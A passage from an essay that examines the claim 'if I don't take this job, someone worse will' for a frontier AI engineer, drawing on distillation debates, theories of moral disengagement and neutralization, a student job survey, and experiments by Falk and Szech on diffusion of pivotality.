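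Followers can also train their models on the leaders' outputs, which people in the field loosely call distillation. Its importance is disputed. In a joint advisory in September 2026, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI called it the core of Chinese companies' development strategy and said it significantly shortens their development times. The researcher Nathan Lambert, in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, replies that it matters less and less, because models now get more of their ability from trial and error later in training. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026) also argues that losing access to the leading models would not slow Chinese developers much. The Chinese commentator She Zongming (2026), in *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？*, points out that Kimi K3.1 Pro appeared after American companies had tightened their defences against distillation.

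One release soon after the defences tightened is weak evidence, because Moonshot could have collected data earlier. Epoch AI takes a middle position and guesses, without much confidence, that distillation makes up for only part of a tenfold disadvantage in computing power. Even if Lambert is right, followers would learn from the leaders' example, and the three-month figure doesn't measure how fast they would progress without it. Hinton's guess that his absence would have delayed progress by a week or two has the same problem, since the people close behind him had presumably read his papers.

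Raschka adds that companies may have reached these scores earlier with private models, in which case the followers are further behind than they look. So three months is probably too short an estimate if all the leaders stopped together. It may well be too long if only one stopped, since the others would carry on and followers could keep learning from them.

### The best case for the claim, and its effect on the race

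The claim is strongest when the job is a fixed position on a team, many people could do it about equally well, and the rejected candidates mostly go into another industry. Such jobs surely exist at frontier AI companies. A defender of the claim can add that computing power limits progress more than staff numbers do. Epoch AI regards computing power as the biggest factor determining which companies can compete at the frontier, and reports that most of what AI companies spend on it goes to experiments. If a team already has more ideas than it has the computing power to test, having one fewer engineer makes little difference. AI systems can also do some of the missing person's work. In April 2026 Epoch AI described the resulting speed-up of AI research as perhaps noticeable, and expected it to become much more important within a few years.

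The case for accepting is stronger still if the job gives its holder discretion over something dangerous. Suppose the job is to decide whether a model has passed its safety tests, and a careless person in it would do three times as much harm as the engineer. Then even with p at 0.5 and F_s at 0, accepting adds 1 − 1.5 = −0.5. The result would stay negative even if the estimates were off by a good deal, so a person with such an offer has a serious reason to take it.

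The engineer's offer fits this description badly. If the company is limited mainly by computing power, her work on cheaper training would ease that limit. 80,000 Hours thinks that larger training runs and better algorithms speed up the field the most, and that building applications on finished models speeds it up the least. She would have a better case for taking a job on the applications team.

Even where the claim is true, people who rely on it help to create the race they use to justify their choice. Suppose ten engineers could each do the job. All ten think the race is dangerous and would refuse if refusing kept the post empty. But each correctly expects the others to accept, so each would accept too. Because all ten reason this way, the company fills the post easily and p is close to 1. If they had all expected one another to refuse, they would also have been right, and the post would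 have stayed empty.

The claim can still be true for each of them. If one engineer refuses alone, the other nine will still say yes, and the post stays empty for perhaps a week. But p partly reflects decisions like hers, and she may be able to change it. She could ask the other nine to refuse too, or sign a public statement with them. The formula treats p as fixed, so it leaves out any effect her choice has on other people's. 80,000 Hours lists this effect among the downsides of harmful work, since taking such a job could encourage others to do the same. For an unknown engineer the effect is probably tiny. For a well-known researcher whose former students are weighing similar offers, it could easily be larger than anything else in the calculation.

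The objection is weaker if the other candidates don't share her worries. Someone who thinks the work is good would apply regardless of what she did. These are often the people she means by "someone worse", and if there are plenty of them, her reasoning isn't what keeps p high.

Among companies the objection is harder to answer. There are few of them, they watch each other closely, and each can cite the others' progress as its reason for continuing. The copying makes this worse. If a leading company continues because a rival is three months behind, and the rival keeps up partly by learning from the leader's models, the leader is helping to create the threat it cites. Before relying on the claim, its managers should estimate how far behind the rival would be a year after they stopped releasing anything it could learn from.

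## Identify which kind of excuse the claim resembles

When the engineer says "If I don't take this job, someone worse will," she might mean that her choice changes nothing, that the blame belongs to the company, that she would do less damage than the other candidate, or that she would do some good once she was there. A 90% chance that the company would fill the post without her matters a great deal to whether her choice changes anything, but it is no evidence that she could do any good. Criminologists and psychologists have sorted justifications like these into types, which can help her work out which claim she is making and which facts she needs to check it, although a claim that fits a type of excuse can still be true.

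### Five techniques and eight mechanisms

Sykes and Matza divided young offenders' justifications into five techniques. A boy who blames bad companions or a slum neighbourhood for what he did is *denying responsibility*. If he says he only "borrowed" the car he stole, he is *denying injury*. He is *denying the victim* if he accepts that somebody got hurt but insists that the person deserved it, as when a pupil wrecks a classroom to get back at an unfair teacher. He is *condemning the condemners* if he changes the subject to the people who disapprove, for example by saying the police are corrupt. And if he says he broke the law because you must "always help a buddy", he is *appealing to higher loyalties*.

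Bandura's theory of moral disengagement has eight mechanisms. Moore, Detert and colleagues (2012), in *Why Employees Do Bad Things*, describe how each of them works in organizations. At an AI company they might sound like this:

| Mechanism | What the person does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Moral justification | Presents the act as serving a greater good | "We have to build it first so that it turns out well." |
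| Euphemistic labelling | Gives the harm a cleaner name | Calling a fraud that the product made possible "an edge case" |
| Advantageous comparison | Sets the act beside something worse | "At least we run safety tests. Our rival hardly bothers." |
| Displacement of responsibility | Attributes the act to people in authority | "The board decides what we release." |
| Diffusion of responsibility | Spreads the act across a group | "Four hundred people worked on this model." |
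| Distortion of consequences | Plays down the harm | "One efficiency gain won't change anything." |
| Dehumanization | Treats the victims as less than people | Referring to users who were harmed as "traffic" |
| Attribution of blame | Holds the victims responsible | "Anyone who takes medical advice from a chatbot is asking for trouble." |

The lists overlap, but Bandura's has no equivalent of condemning the condemners. The engineer would be doing this if she told the friend who recoiled from her offer that he would take the money too. Neither list has a category for the claim that someone else would do the same thing.

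### Where "someone else will" belongs

*A Model of Neutralization Techniques* (Kaptein and van Helvoort, 2018) covers the claim "if not me, someone worse". Kaptein and van Helvoort collected examples of justifications from research on crime, psychology, ethics and management, merged the similar ones, and sorted the remaining 1,251 into four categories. People can distort the facts, negate the norm, blame the circumstances or, as a last resort, hide behind their own weaknesses. Each category contains three techniques, and each technique has five subtechniques, for a total of sixty subtechniques.

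The argument that someone else will do it, and in a worse way, is a form of negating the norm. It uses a technique that Kaptein and van Helvoort call relativizing the violation, in which people compare themselves with others. Litterers use a similar excuse when they say that a gum wrapper is nothing compared with the damage violent criminals do.

On this reading, the speaker admits breaking a norm and says only that it isn't so bad. That may be true of many people who use the argument, but it needn't be true of the engineer. If she believes that taking the job would lower the total harm, she thinks she would be doing the right thing, and her claim belongs under another of their headings, appealing to higher goals. If she means that nobody would be worse off, she is denying the consequences, which they count as distorting the facts. She might also say that her work will have no effect unless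 her managers decide to use it. They call this the "excuse from null cause", a name they take from an earlier writer, and put it under blaming the circumstances, along with the question "Why should I be the first?" So her sentence could go into three of the four categories, depending on what she means.

Kaptein and van Helvoort ordered the categories by how much room each leaves for another excuse. Someone who fails to convince people that the facts are different can still dispute the norm, but someone who blames her circumstances has implicitly accepted that the act was wrong. Kaptein and van Helvoort expect people to start with the excuses that concede least, though they offer this as a hypothesis for others to test. The engineer's friends could listen for this progression. If she begins with "it makes no difference", moves on to "I'd be more careful than he would", and ends with "it's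 the managers who decide", she has probably changed her claim each time somebody questioned it.

Kaptein and van Helvoort gave thirty of the examples to nine academics and practitioners to see whether they would sort them the same way. The nine chose the same subtechnique as the researchers 85% of the time and the same technique 93% of the time, which is good agreement with sixty options to choose from. But all thirty examples came from a collection of justifications for behaviour that researchers already regarded as deviant. The exercise therefore shows that people can tell one kind of excuse from another, but not whether they can tell an excuse from a good reason.

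### What to check for each version

If the engineer means that *her choice changes nothing*, she is denying injury, in Sykes and Matza's terms. Her claim is true only if the company is almost certain to fill the post, the runner-up would do about as much harm in it as she would, and he would do no harm if she took the post instead. People tend to check only the first condition and forget the harm the runner-up could do at a rival.

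She might instead mean that *the blame belongs elsewhere*, which is a denial of responsibility. The number of applicants matters much less here. If forty people want the job and she gets it, she is still the one who makes training cheaper. It matters more whether anything forces her to take the job and how much she would decide for herself once there. She can keep her current $180,000 job, so she can hardly claim to have no choice. She could also ask who chooses the team's projects. If she would choose her own, she can't say that she only carries out instructions.

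*Someone worse* is an advantageous comparison, and the danger is that she chooses the comparison herself. She can imagine a successor as reckless as she needs him to be. She should find out what she can about the actual runner-up, such as whether he has ever delayed a project over a safety problem. The post might also stay empty or go to someone more careful than she is. She should also ask what the runner-up is worse at, because if he is a worse engineer, he may do less damage.

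Finally, she may mean that *her being there helps*. This is a moral justification. Being more careful than the runner-up doesn't establish it, because she could be more careful without changing a single decision. She needs evidence that people in such posts change decisions. She could ask employees who joined with the same hope to name a decision that went differently because of them, and then ask someone else who was present, since people may remember having more influence than they did.

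The same sentence expresses all of these versions, so it is easy to switch between them without noticing. But some of them conflict. If anybody else would do the work with the same result, her being there doesn't help. She could consistently say that her engineering changes nothing while her contribution to meetings does some good, but those are two claims, and she needs evidence for both. It would help to write down which version she means before she looks anything up.

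### Measuring the tendency to make excuses

Psychologists usually measure moral disengagement by asking people how much they agree with general justifications for bad behaviour. Bandura, Barbaranelli and colleagues (1996), in *Mechanisms of Moral Disengagement in the Exercise of Moral Agency*, did this with children. Kaptein and van Helvoort quote one of the statements, that it is okay to insult a classmate because beating him or her is worse.

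Moore and colleagues wanted a short questionnaire for adults, so they tested 74 statements on 454 people in full-time work and eventually kept eight, one for each mechanism. People rate each statement on a seven-point scale, and their score is the average. Moore and colleagues also tried treating the mechanisms separately, but they found that it made no practical difference. The questionnaire therefore measures how readily someone makes excuses in general, and the engineer can't use it to find out which kind she favours.

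In one of their studies, 272 American undergraduates filled in the questionnaire. A month later, most of them reported how often they had done thirteen dishonest things, such as taking cheap items from a shop. The correlation between questionnaire scores and reported misconduct was 0.31, which means that differences in the scores accounted for roughly 10% of the differences in reported misconduct. Once the researchers had allowed for manipulativeness, empathy, how much people cared about being moral and how much they wanted to look good, the scores accounted for only another 3%.

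In another study, MBA students imagined being a junior trader whose supervisor wanted them to fax fraudulent information to a client. Eighteen per cent wrote that they would send it. Saying they would send it had a correlation of 0.23 with their scores. After the researchers allowed for moral reasoning and general ethical outlook, each extra point on the seven-point scale multiplied the odds of sending the fax by 2.15. One more point would raise an 18% chance of sending it to about 32%.

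These relationships are modest, and candour may explain part of the first one, because a student who admits to agreeing with a bad excuse may also be more willing to admit to stealing. Moore and colleagues also found that the scores predicted unethical behaviour reported by supervisors and co-workers, which candour is less likely to explain.

It is harder to show that the excuses cause the misconduct. The undergraduates reported things they had already done, some of which may have happened before they filled in the first questionnaire. Misconduct may also lead to the excuses. *Withstanding moral disengagement*, a study of how harmful behaviour at work becomes routine, includes a path from the behaviour to later disengagement.

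Ogunfowora and colleagues (2021) combined the workplace research in a meta-analysis, a statistical summary of many studies. They looked at misconduct, helpful behaviour, job performance and intentions to quit, and tested Bandura's account of how disengagement leads to misconduct. Combining studies makes the estimate of a correlation more precise, but where the studies ask the same people about both their excuses and their conduct, the combined estimate has the same weakness as the individual studies.

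A high score would give the engineer a reason to check her claim with particular care. It would tell her nothing about the runner-up.

### Students looking for jobs

*Cost-of-Ethics Crisis* (Abdalla, Abdalla and colleagues, 2026) looked for moral disengagement in what people wrote about a real decision. The researchers surveyed 129 computer science students and recent graduates in Canada and the United States about their job searches. Ninety were in their fourth year or had just graduated. The researchers recruited them through university departments, professors and Reddit forums, and consider the sample too small to be representative. Of the six considerations the survey listed, pay was the most important to respondents overall and ethical concerns were the least. About 65% had applied to at least one of Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Meta and Microsoft.

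Participants said how concerned they were about their labour being used for military purposes, by a company with exploitative working conditions, or in ways that harm the environment, privacy or mental health. For each issue they chose one of four statements, ranging from "This is not a concern of mine" to a statement that they would not apply to any company involved. They could explain their choice in an optional text box.

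Two of the authors sorted the written answers into categories that they developed as they read. Each first coded some answers alone, and they settled disagreements by discussion. They don't report how often they agreed before discussing. The most common category was moral disengagement, with 18% of respondents. That is about 23 people if the percentage refers to all 129 respondents, or 16 if it refers to the 90 used for most of the results.

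The 18% comes from students' explanations of how concerned they were, so it isn't the share who used the replaceability claim, which came up in reply to a later question. That question was for people who had expressed concern about an issue and had also applied to a company involved in it. The survey listed examples, such as Amazon's cloud services for the US military, and asked whether this changed their opinion of applying. People who said yes then explained how. Abdalla and colleagues write that students commonly argued that the company would hire somebody else, but they give no number. The groups were small, and for each issue only 12 to 17 of the ninety answered the accompanying question about whether they had known of the examples.

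One student wrote that the company would otherwise "hire an Indian for pennies" and "put out infinitely worse stuff". Prejudice aside, the answer shows how vague "worse" can be. The student seems to mean lower quality, which is no reason to think that a successor would do more harm. The student had also apparently just agreed that the information mattered, which fits Sykes and Matza's theory that people still accept a norm while making an exception to it.

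The survey probably also recorded some conflicts where there were none. The researchers asked these follow-up questions of everyone who had any concern, even a slight one. But the statement for a slight concern about military work said that the person would avoid teams directly involved in it and still apply to other teams at the same company. A student who chose that statement and then applied to work on Google Maps was acting consistently with it.

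### Who decides what counts as an excuse

A researcher classifying people's answers who thinks a job is wrong can label almost any defence of it as some kind of excuse. Kaptein and van Helvoort's examples include "I just didn't have any other choice", which is sometimes true. In the students' survey, one respondent felt protected by mass data collection and had nothing to hide, and Abdalla and colleagues treat this answer as minimizing harm. They say such answers show a lack of understanding of the harms of surveillance. They may be right, but a student who doesn't see the harm has no guilt to escape, so the answer sounds more like ignorance or disagreement than moral disengagement.

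They didn't put every view they disliked into this category. They put students who thought it would be an honour to serve their country through military work in a separate one, for people whose values matched the companies'. They also acknowledge that a student who seems unconcerned may have other ethical priorities.

Dahl and Waltzer (2018), in *Moral disengagement as psychological construct*, take the objection further. They argue that moral principles are central to how people decide, and that in complicated situations people sometimes have to violate one principle to follow another. For example, a woman who believes in honesty might lie to a violent man about where his wife is staying. A researcher who disapproved of the lie could code her reason as a moral justification in Bandura's sense, but on Dahl and Waltzer's view, she has weighed two principles and acted on the more important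 one. Sykes and Matza nearly concede this about their own fifth technique, since they say that a person who puts a friend before the law may believe in both.

Oskar Schindler could truthfully have said that if he didn't run his factory, someone crueller would. A profiteer in the same trade could have said the same, and anyone classifying their excuses from that sentence alone would have to put them in the same category. The two men differed in what they did. Schindler deliberately kept his armaments factory at Brünnlitz unproductive, which made sense only if he was sincere.

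Sykes and Matza didn't mean their labels to refute anyone, since they set aside the question of whether the justifications were valid. People who use such labels don't always set it aside. Abdalla and colleagues found that students relied heavily on moral disengagement, then recommended that teachers equip them to "recognize flawed reasoning". Even the more limited claim that a justification relieves guilt needs evidence that the person felt less guilty or would otherwise have held back, and a sentence in a text box is rarely enough to show either.

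Bandura's definition of moral disengagement is narrower than the way coders apply it. A person disengages only if she holds a standard that condemns the act and sets that standard aside in this case. The engineer could be disengaging, because she thinks the race is dangerous and would be speeding it up. A colleague who thinks the race is good for everybody can't be disengaging, even if he is wrong. To apply the definition, a coder has to find out what the speaker believes, ideally before the speaker gets the offer.

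For the behaviour Moore and colleagues had in mind, the questionnaire must pick up something besides the researchers' disapproval, because it predicts misconduct. They chose statements about things like lying, cheating and stealing, which almost everybody thinks are wrong, so it hardly matters who does the scoring. But people disagree about whether frontier AI work is wrong in the first place, and the evidence about shoplifting and fraudulent faxes doesn't show who is right.

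Researchers could test how much coders' opinions of the work affect their labels by comparing how coders who approve of it and coders who don't label the same answers. They could also include the reasons of people who refused the work. An engineer who turns down an offer because "others will follow my example" is also appealing to a greater good, and her prediction may be just as doubtful. If coders label such appeals disengagement only when an engineer accepts the job, the label depends on what they think of the job.

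## Find out when the justification appeared

Coders who disagree about whether a justification is an excuse can still agree on when somebody first gave it. The date matters because it limits what the justification could have influenced. If the engineer thought of the careless successor before she applied, the thought may have helped her decide to apply. If it first came to her a week after she signed the contract, it played no part in her signing, but it could still make her feel better about herself and make the next step easier, such as taking on a project she would once have refused.

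Criminologists have argued about the usual order for more than seventy years, mostly over embezzlers and delinquent teenagers.

### Before the first offence or after it

The sociologist Donald Cressey interviewed about 125 American prisoners who had accepted positions of financial trust in good faith and then abused them. Cressey (1952), in *Application and Verification of the Differential Association Theory*, reported that they hadn't needed new skills. One accountant told him that students learn how to embezzle from their lessons on detecting it. Cressey concluded that the prisoners had needed a "key verbalization", a way of describing the act to themselves that fitted their idea of themselves as honest. A man might tell himself that he was only borrowing the money. In a later book, quoted in Schuchter and Levi (2015), *Beyond the Fraud Triangle*, Cressey wrote that such rationalizations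 "were always present before the criminal act took place".

Sykes and Matza more cautiously proposed the same order for delinquents, with the excuse coming before the act. They offered it as a hypothesis, called the existing research "scattered and fragmentary", and acknowledged that some delinquents may be so cut off from respectable society that they need no excuse. People can excuse an act in advance because they can foresee guilt. For example, a boy who expects to feel bad about taking money from his aunt's purse can justify it to himself on the bus to her house.

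The lack of evidence is a more serious problem. Dickinson and Jacques (2019), in *Drug Sellers' Neutralizations of Guiltless Drug Sales*, write that there has been little empirical support for the claim that excuses come before a person's first offence of a given kind. They cite Travis Hirschi (1969), William Minor (1984), and a review by Shadd Maruna and Heith Copes (2005) for the view that the excuse probably follows the first offence, then relieves the guilt that the offender expects to feel about the next one. Criminologists call this *hardening*. Suppose a clerk takes £50 on impulse, decides over the weekend that the firm underpays him, and uses that excuse to take £200 the following month. His excuse came after the first theft but before the second, so whether it came "before the act" depends on which theft is meant.

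An earlier survey fits this account. Minor (1981), in an article also called *Techniques of Neutralization*, asked 478 students twice about minor misbehaviour, such as fighting and marijuana use, and about which excuses they accepted. Accepting excuses predicted later behaviour better among students who had already done the thing than among those who hadn't. He had expected the opposite, because the theory implies that people new to an act have more guilt to overcome. The result is only suggestive, though, because a student who has smoked marijuana and means to do it again may just give answers that match his plans.

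### What offenders remember

Cressey's prisoners described their thoughts after they had been convicted. In at least 80% of cases, neither he nor the prisoner could identify where the justification had come from, although he asked in at least four ways. A man who can't remember where he got the idea that he was only borrowing may not remember when he got it either. Cressey also drew his conclusion only from people who had abused their positions, so his sample left out any accountant who told himself the same thing but left the money alone.

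Interviewing more prisoners doesn't solve this, because they are also looking back. Klenowski and Copes (2013), in *Looking Back at Other People's Money*, repeated the study with 25 men in federal prisons for crimes committed at work. They found strong support for the role of justifications but little for another of Cressey's conditions, that the offender has a problem he feels unable to share with anyone. About half the men mentioned no such problem.

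Schuchter and Levi used much the same method as Cressey but, taking their interviewees at their word, found no explicit rationalizations. They interviewed thirteen convicted fraudsters in Switzerland and Austria, none of them in prison at the time. Some said they had never thought they were doing anything wrong. Others recalled an inner voice that told them to stop and that grew quieter the longer nobody noticed the fraud. Schuchter and Levi suspect that the rationalizations Cressey reported were partly his own interpretation. They also warn that later events can distort offenders' memories, so interviews are not a reliable record of what offenders thought at the time. This applies to their own interviews too, and they point out that a convicted executive who wants his reputation back has good reason to show that he has a conscience.

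An interviewer can even prompt the justification. Dickinson and Jacques drew on interviews in which drug sellers in Atlanta answered the question "Do you feel guilty about dealing drugs?" A seller who had never considered it could make up a justification on the spot, and the interviewer could not tell it from one he had relied on for years.

Sometimes a record from the time survives. Kareem Serageldin, who ran structured credit trading at Credit Suisse, pleaded guilty in 2013 to conspiring to falsify the bank's records by overstating the value of securities. He told the court that he had learned in late 2007 what his subordinates were doing and had let it continue. *The Making of a Mismarker*, an essay on the case, compares this account with the complaint by the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which said he initiated the scheme that August. Recorded calls suggest he did more than let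 it continue. In October he said he wanted "to be up a little bit of money today", and in January he said they should lower some values "because someone is going to spot this".

The essay treats this as self-deception. It may have been, but Serageldin was also facing a recommended sentence of 57 months, which gave him an incentive to describe himself as passive whatever he believed. The recordings are good evidence of what he did and of the pressure he felt to show a profit, but not of what he told himself in August, which he had no reason to say on the phone.

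### Following the same people over time

Researchers can avoid relying on distant memories by questioning the same people repeatedly. In its simplest form, such a *panel study* compares two equations:

later excuses = a × earlier excuses + b × earlier offences

later offences = c × earlier offences + d × earlier excuses

The terms a and c account for people's tendency to stay as they were. The important comparison is between b, the path from conduct to excuses, and d, the path from excuses to conduct. Suppose, using invented numbers, that both scales are standardized, b is 0.3 and d is 0.1. If two teenagers accepted excuses equally at the first interview but one had offended one standard deviation more, we would expect that teenager to be 0.3 standard deviations more accepting of excuses at the second. If they had equal records but one was one standard deviation more accepting of excuses,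 we would expect that teenager to offend only 0.1 standard deviations more.

Dickinson and Jacques cite a 1994 study by Robert Agnew as an exception to the general lack of support for Sykes and Matza's claim that the excuse comes before the offense. It used two interviews, a year apart, with about 1,600 American adolescents. Few of them approved of violence in general, but many accepted excuses for it in particular situations, mostly excuses that blamed the victim. Accepting these excuses appeared to contribute to later violence, especially among adolescents who disapproved of violence and had delinquent friends. The stronger effect among those who disapproved is good evidence for the theory, because someone who sees nothing wrong with hitting people doesn't need an excuse.

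By contrast, Rebellon, Manasse and colleagues (2014), in *Rationalizing Delinquency*, found that behaviour affected attitudes much more than attitudes affected behaviour. They used data on 626 young people from the New Hampshire Youth Study. They first checked that the questions about attitudes and behaviour measured different things, because otherwise they could have been comparing delinquency with itself. They then fitted structural equation models, which estimate several equations together, and controlled for other differences between the participants. They describe the support for influence in both directions as "qualified".

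Two years earlier, Morris and Copes (2012) had reported nearly the reverse in *Exploring the Temporal Dynamics of the Neutralization/Delinquency Relationship*. In one cohort of the Denver Youth Survey, accepting excuses predicted delinquency more robustly than delinquency predicted accepting excuses, though many effects varied with the type of offence.

These findings may conflict partly because the researchers measured different things. Rebellon and colleagues studied attitudes towards delinquency, while Morris and Copes measured acceptance of excuses for particular kinds of offence. A teenager can think shoplifting is wrong and still think it's all right to steal from a shop that cheats people. His acceptance of that excuse might then predict whether he steals from the shop much better than his general attitude would. If so, the New Hampshire result is weaker evidence against Sykes and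 Matza than it looks, because their theory is about people who still think offending is wrong but make an exception.

Excuses and offences may also have a common cause. Topalli, Higgins and Copes (2014), in *Causal Model of Neutralization Acceptance and Delinquency*, found that juveniles fell into four groups, which followed parallel paths from age 12 to 16. The groups that accepted more excuses also offended more. Their model attributed an effect to the excuses, but we would expect parallel paths if temperament or family had made some children both readier with excuses and more delinquent before they turned twelve. Topalli and colleagues themselves argue for treating the habit of making excuses as a lasting difference between people.

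Panel studies can show which of two things better predicts a later change in the other, but not what happened between interviews. A girl might make friends in October who shoplift and joke that the shops can afford it. By the following summer she accepts the excuse and has stolen something, but neither necessarily caused the other. She could also have thought of the excuse and stolen something on the same afternoon. Many participants will also have committed their first offence before the first interview, so these studies can't settle the dispute about first offences. To isolate the effect of an excuse, researchers would have to give it to some people, withhold it from others and compare what they did.

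The influence probably runs both ways, and nobody has a reliable estimate of the relative size of the two effects, even for teenagers. The engineer can't look up whether her own justification came first.

### Keep a dated record

But she can write down her reasons as she goes, which Cressey's prisoners had not done. Someone considering this kind of work should write them down before applying, before any offer arrives, and again some months after joining.

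She should write the first entry before applying, because applying could itself change her attitude. If conduct changes attitudes as much as the New Hampshire study suggests, a person who has spent two weekends on a company's programming test may already think better of the company. That is a big extrapolation from a finding about delinquency, but writing the entry early takes no extra work. She has to write the second entry before the offer so that the salary can't influence it. She should write the third before rereading the other two, or she will be tempted to make it agree with them.

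In each entry, she should list her reasons in order of importance, including the pay. She should also record how harmful she thinks the work is, how likely the company is to fill the post without her, her evidence for that, and what would make her refuse or leave. If she emails the entry to a friend, neither of them has to trust her memory of the date, and she can't quietly revise what she wrote.

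The engineer already has her offer, so she is too late for two of the three entries. She should write the remaining one today, before she signs, and then look for whatever she wrote when she applied. Suppose she finds that she told her brother that week, "They have forty times our computing power and I'm bored." She didn't mention a careless successor, which is some evidence that she wasn't thinking of one, though she may not have told him all her reasons.

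A colleague of hers starts writing down his thinking in March, before he applies. He writes that he wants harder problems, that speeding up training is probably harmful, and that the company has a 50% chance of finding somebody as good as him. In May, after his interviews, he still says 50%, and adds that he would refuse to work on training speed. He joins in June. By December he is working on training speed, puts the chance at 95%, and lists "someone else would do it" as his main reason for working there.

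### What a late reason proves

The reason the colleague gave in December is unlikely to be why he joined in June. By then he had twice considered whether someone else would take the job, judged the odds about even, and ranked other things above it. If he tells people he took the job because somebody else would have done it anyway, he is contradicting his own record.

The 95% could still be right. He has spent six months inside the company and may have watched it fill three vacancies, each within a month, which would be a good reason to revise the guess he made in March. He also may not be rationalizing now, since he could have taken the job for one reason and stayed for another.

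To tell whether he learned something or is making an excuse, he should ask what he found out between May and December and whether it would have changed his estimate in May. If he can name the three vacancies, a friend can check them. He should also say whether any posts stayed empty, since someone who wants to believe he is replaceable will remember the ones that were filled. If he can only point to the fact that he now does the work, the change in his estimate deserves suspicion.

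If he had written in March that someone worse would take the job, the entry would show only that the thought came first and so could have influenced him. Sykes and Matza expect excuses to come first too. And a person who knows he will compare his entries later can put the creditable reason at the top from the start.

What he wrote about refusing is harder to fake in this way. In May he said he would not work on training speed, and in December he was working on it. He may have a good explanation, but "someone else would do it" is not enough by itself, because he considered that possibility in May and decided to refuse anyway. If he now thinks 95% changes the answer when 50% did not, he should write down why, with the date.

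## Learn how strongly the claim changes behaviour

A dated record can show when a reason appeared, but not what the person would have done without it. Economists have tested the effect of such a reason by giving some people a choice in which harm happens only if they cause it, giving others a choice in which somebody else will probably cause it anyway, and comparing how many in each group choose to cause it.

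### Eight people and eight mice

In May 2012, the economists Armin Falk and Nora Szech offered students in Bonn €10 each to let a mouse die. The students read that the mouse was young and healthy and would live for about two years if they saved it, and they watched a video of mice dying as gas filled their cage. Their 2016 paper, *Diffusion of Being Pivotal and Immoral Outcomes*, reports that 45.9% of the students who decided alone took the money.

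Another 128 students decided in groups of eight, and each group had eight mice. Each student could again take €10 or nothing, without knowing what the others chose. If even one student took the money, all eight of the group's mice died. 58.6% of the students took it, and all sixteen groups lost their mice. An expanded manuscript by Falk, Neuber and Szech (2019), which the *Review of Economic Studies* published in 2020 under the same title, gives the figure for the first 124 students as 46.0%, the correct rounding of 57 out of 124.

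One person's choice matters only when all seven others refuse the money. If q is the share of people who take it, the chance of that is (1 − q)⁷. With q at 0.586, that is 0.414⁷, or about 0.2%. A student who told himself that the mice would die whatever he did was therefore almost certainly right. But only the students' choices killed any mice in the experiment. If three people in a group took the money, each could truthfully say that the mice would have died anyway because of the other two, even though the three together had killed all eight.

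The death of every group's mice is weak evidence of how people behaved, because a group's mice survived only if all eight members refused the money. If group members had been no readier to take it than the students who decided alone, the chance of all eight refusing would have been 0.54⁸, or 0.7%, and there would still have been an 89% chance that all sixteen groups lost their mice. The gap of 12.6 percentage points between the two conditions is the better measure of the excuse's effect. By that measure, 59 of every 100 group members took the money and about 46 would have taken it alone, so most of those who took it would have done so without the excuse.

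That comparison may understate the effect, because the group members were risking eight mice instead of one. Falk and colleagues tried to correct for this with a simple model, in which a person takes the €10 if it is worth more to her than the eight mice multiplied by the chance that her choice decides whether they die. Someone who would give up €100 to save the mice refuses the €10 if she thinks that chance is 50%, since half of €100 is more than €10, but takes it if she thinks the chance is 5%. At the true chance of 0.2%, taking the money makes sense for anyone who values the eight mice at less than about €4,800. They fitted the model to the students' choices and beliefs, and estimated that only 8.9% would have let eight mice die for €10 if the decision had been theirs alone. If so, the excuse changed the choices of about 50 people in every 100, not 13. But the estimate assumes that the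 beliefs the students reported were unrelated to how much they cared about the mice.

### Estimates or justifications

Falk and Szech asked the group members how likely it was that all seven others had refused. A quarter of them put it above 35%, though the true figure was about 0.2%. Of the students who took the money, 91% put the chance at 20% or less, compared with 40% of those who refused.

Students who took the money may have decided afterwards that their choice didn't matter, rather than taking it for that reason. They answered this question just after choosing, and those who had condemned eight mice had a reason to believe that the mice would have died anyway. Falk and Szech acknowledge that some answers could be attempts to justify the choice. Students may also have assumed that other people would choose as they had.

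A second experiment addressed part of this worry. Students could keep €10 or give €15 to a charity for children with cancer. In the groups of eight, the charity got its €120 only if all eight gave. Falk and colleagues found that 39.7% kept the money when deciding alone and 58.3% did in groups, a larger gap than with the mice. They then paid 87 outside students to guess how likely a group member's choice was to matter. On average, the outsiders guessed slightly lower than the group members had. If the group members had been inventing excuses, we would expect them to have guessed lower than the outsiders.

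But opposite distortions can cancel out in an average. Students who kept the money might have lowered their guesses to excuse themselves, while those who gave it up might have raised theirs to feel the sacrifice was worthwhile.

The second round is more convincing because the students already knew, when they chose, whether anyone in their group had kept the money in the first. They had not expected to choose again, and the groups stayed the same. The share who kept the money rose by 12.5 percentage points in the groups and by less than one point among students deciding alone. Replaceability is the obvious explanation, though a student who had given up €10 for nothing might also have resented being the only one to pay.

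In a third version, the eight students chose in turn, and each saw what the earlier ones had done. About 32% kept the money while the donation was still intact, compared with about 95% once somebody had destroyed it. Of those who chose first, 43% kept the money, which is similar to the share among people deciding alone. So people used the excuse most when the harm had already happened. The engineer is not in that position, because she is only predicting that someone else would replace her.

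A minority of students did not use the excuse. Among those in the mouse groups who thought there was no chance that refusing would help a mouse, 17.9% still turned down the €10. Some may have misunderstood the rules, but others presumably thought it wrong to take part whatever the result.

Other people seem willing to give up some money to leave the result in doubt. Falk and Szech let 110 students choose any probability from 0 to 100% that a mouse would die, and paid them that percentage of €20. About 32% chose a probability in between, so a student might accept a 30% risk for €6 and never find out what happened to the mouse. These students took 42 seconds on average to decide, while those who chose 0 or 100% took less than 30. Falk and Szech think an uncertain outcome helps people keep a good opinion of themselves. The students could also be making an ordinary compromise because they want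 the first few euros more than the last few. If the engineer is drawn to a job whose connection to harm is hard to trace, she should check whether it actually does less harm.

### Markets with and without replacements

People often use the replacement excuse about buying and selling. Falk and Szech also ran the best-known experiment on morals in markets. In 2013 they compared the students who had decided alone with pairs who bargained over how to split €20, knowing that a mouse would die if they reached a deal. Of the students who decided alone, 46% were willing to let a mouse die for €10 or less, compared with 72% of the sellers in the pairs. Falk and Szech concluded that markets erode moral values.

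But the students deciding alone had made one choice, and the pairs had bargained for ten rounds. Bartling, Fehr and Özdemir (2020), in *Does Market Interaction Erode Moral Values?*, separated the two differences in an experiment with 666 students in Zurich. Their participants could take up to 20 Swiss francs, but then the researchers would not donate the 60 francs that paid for a leprosy patient's operation in India. The figures are the shares who were willing to cancel the donation for 10 francs or less at least once:

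| | One round | Ten rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding without a market | 41.2% | 69.4% |
| Bargaining in a market | 41.8% | 74.5% |

Comparing the top left figure with the bottom right one reproduces the original result. When the number of rounds was the same, the market made no significant difference.

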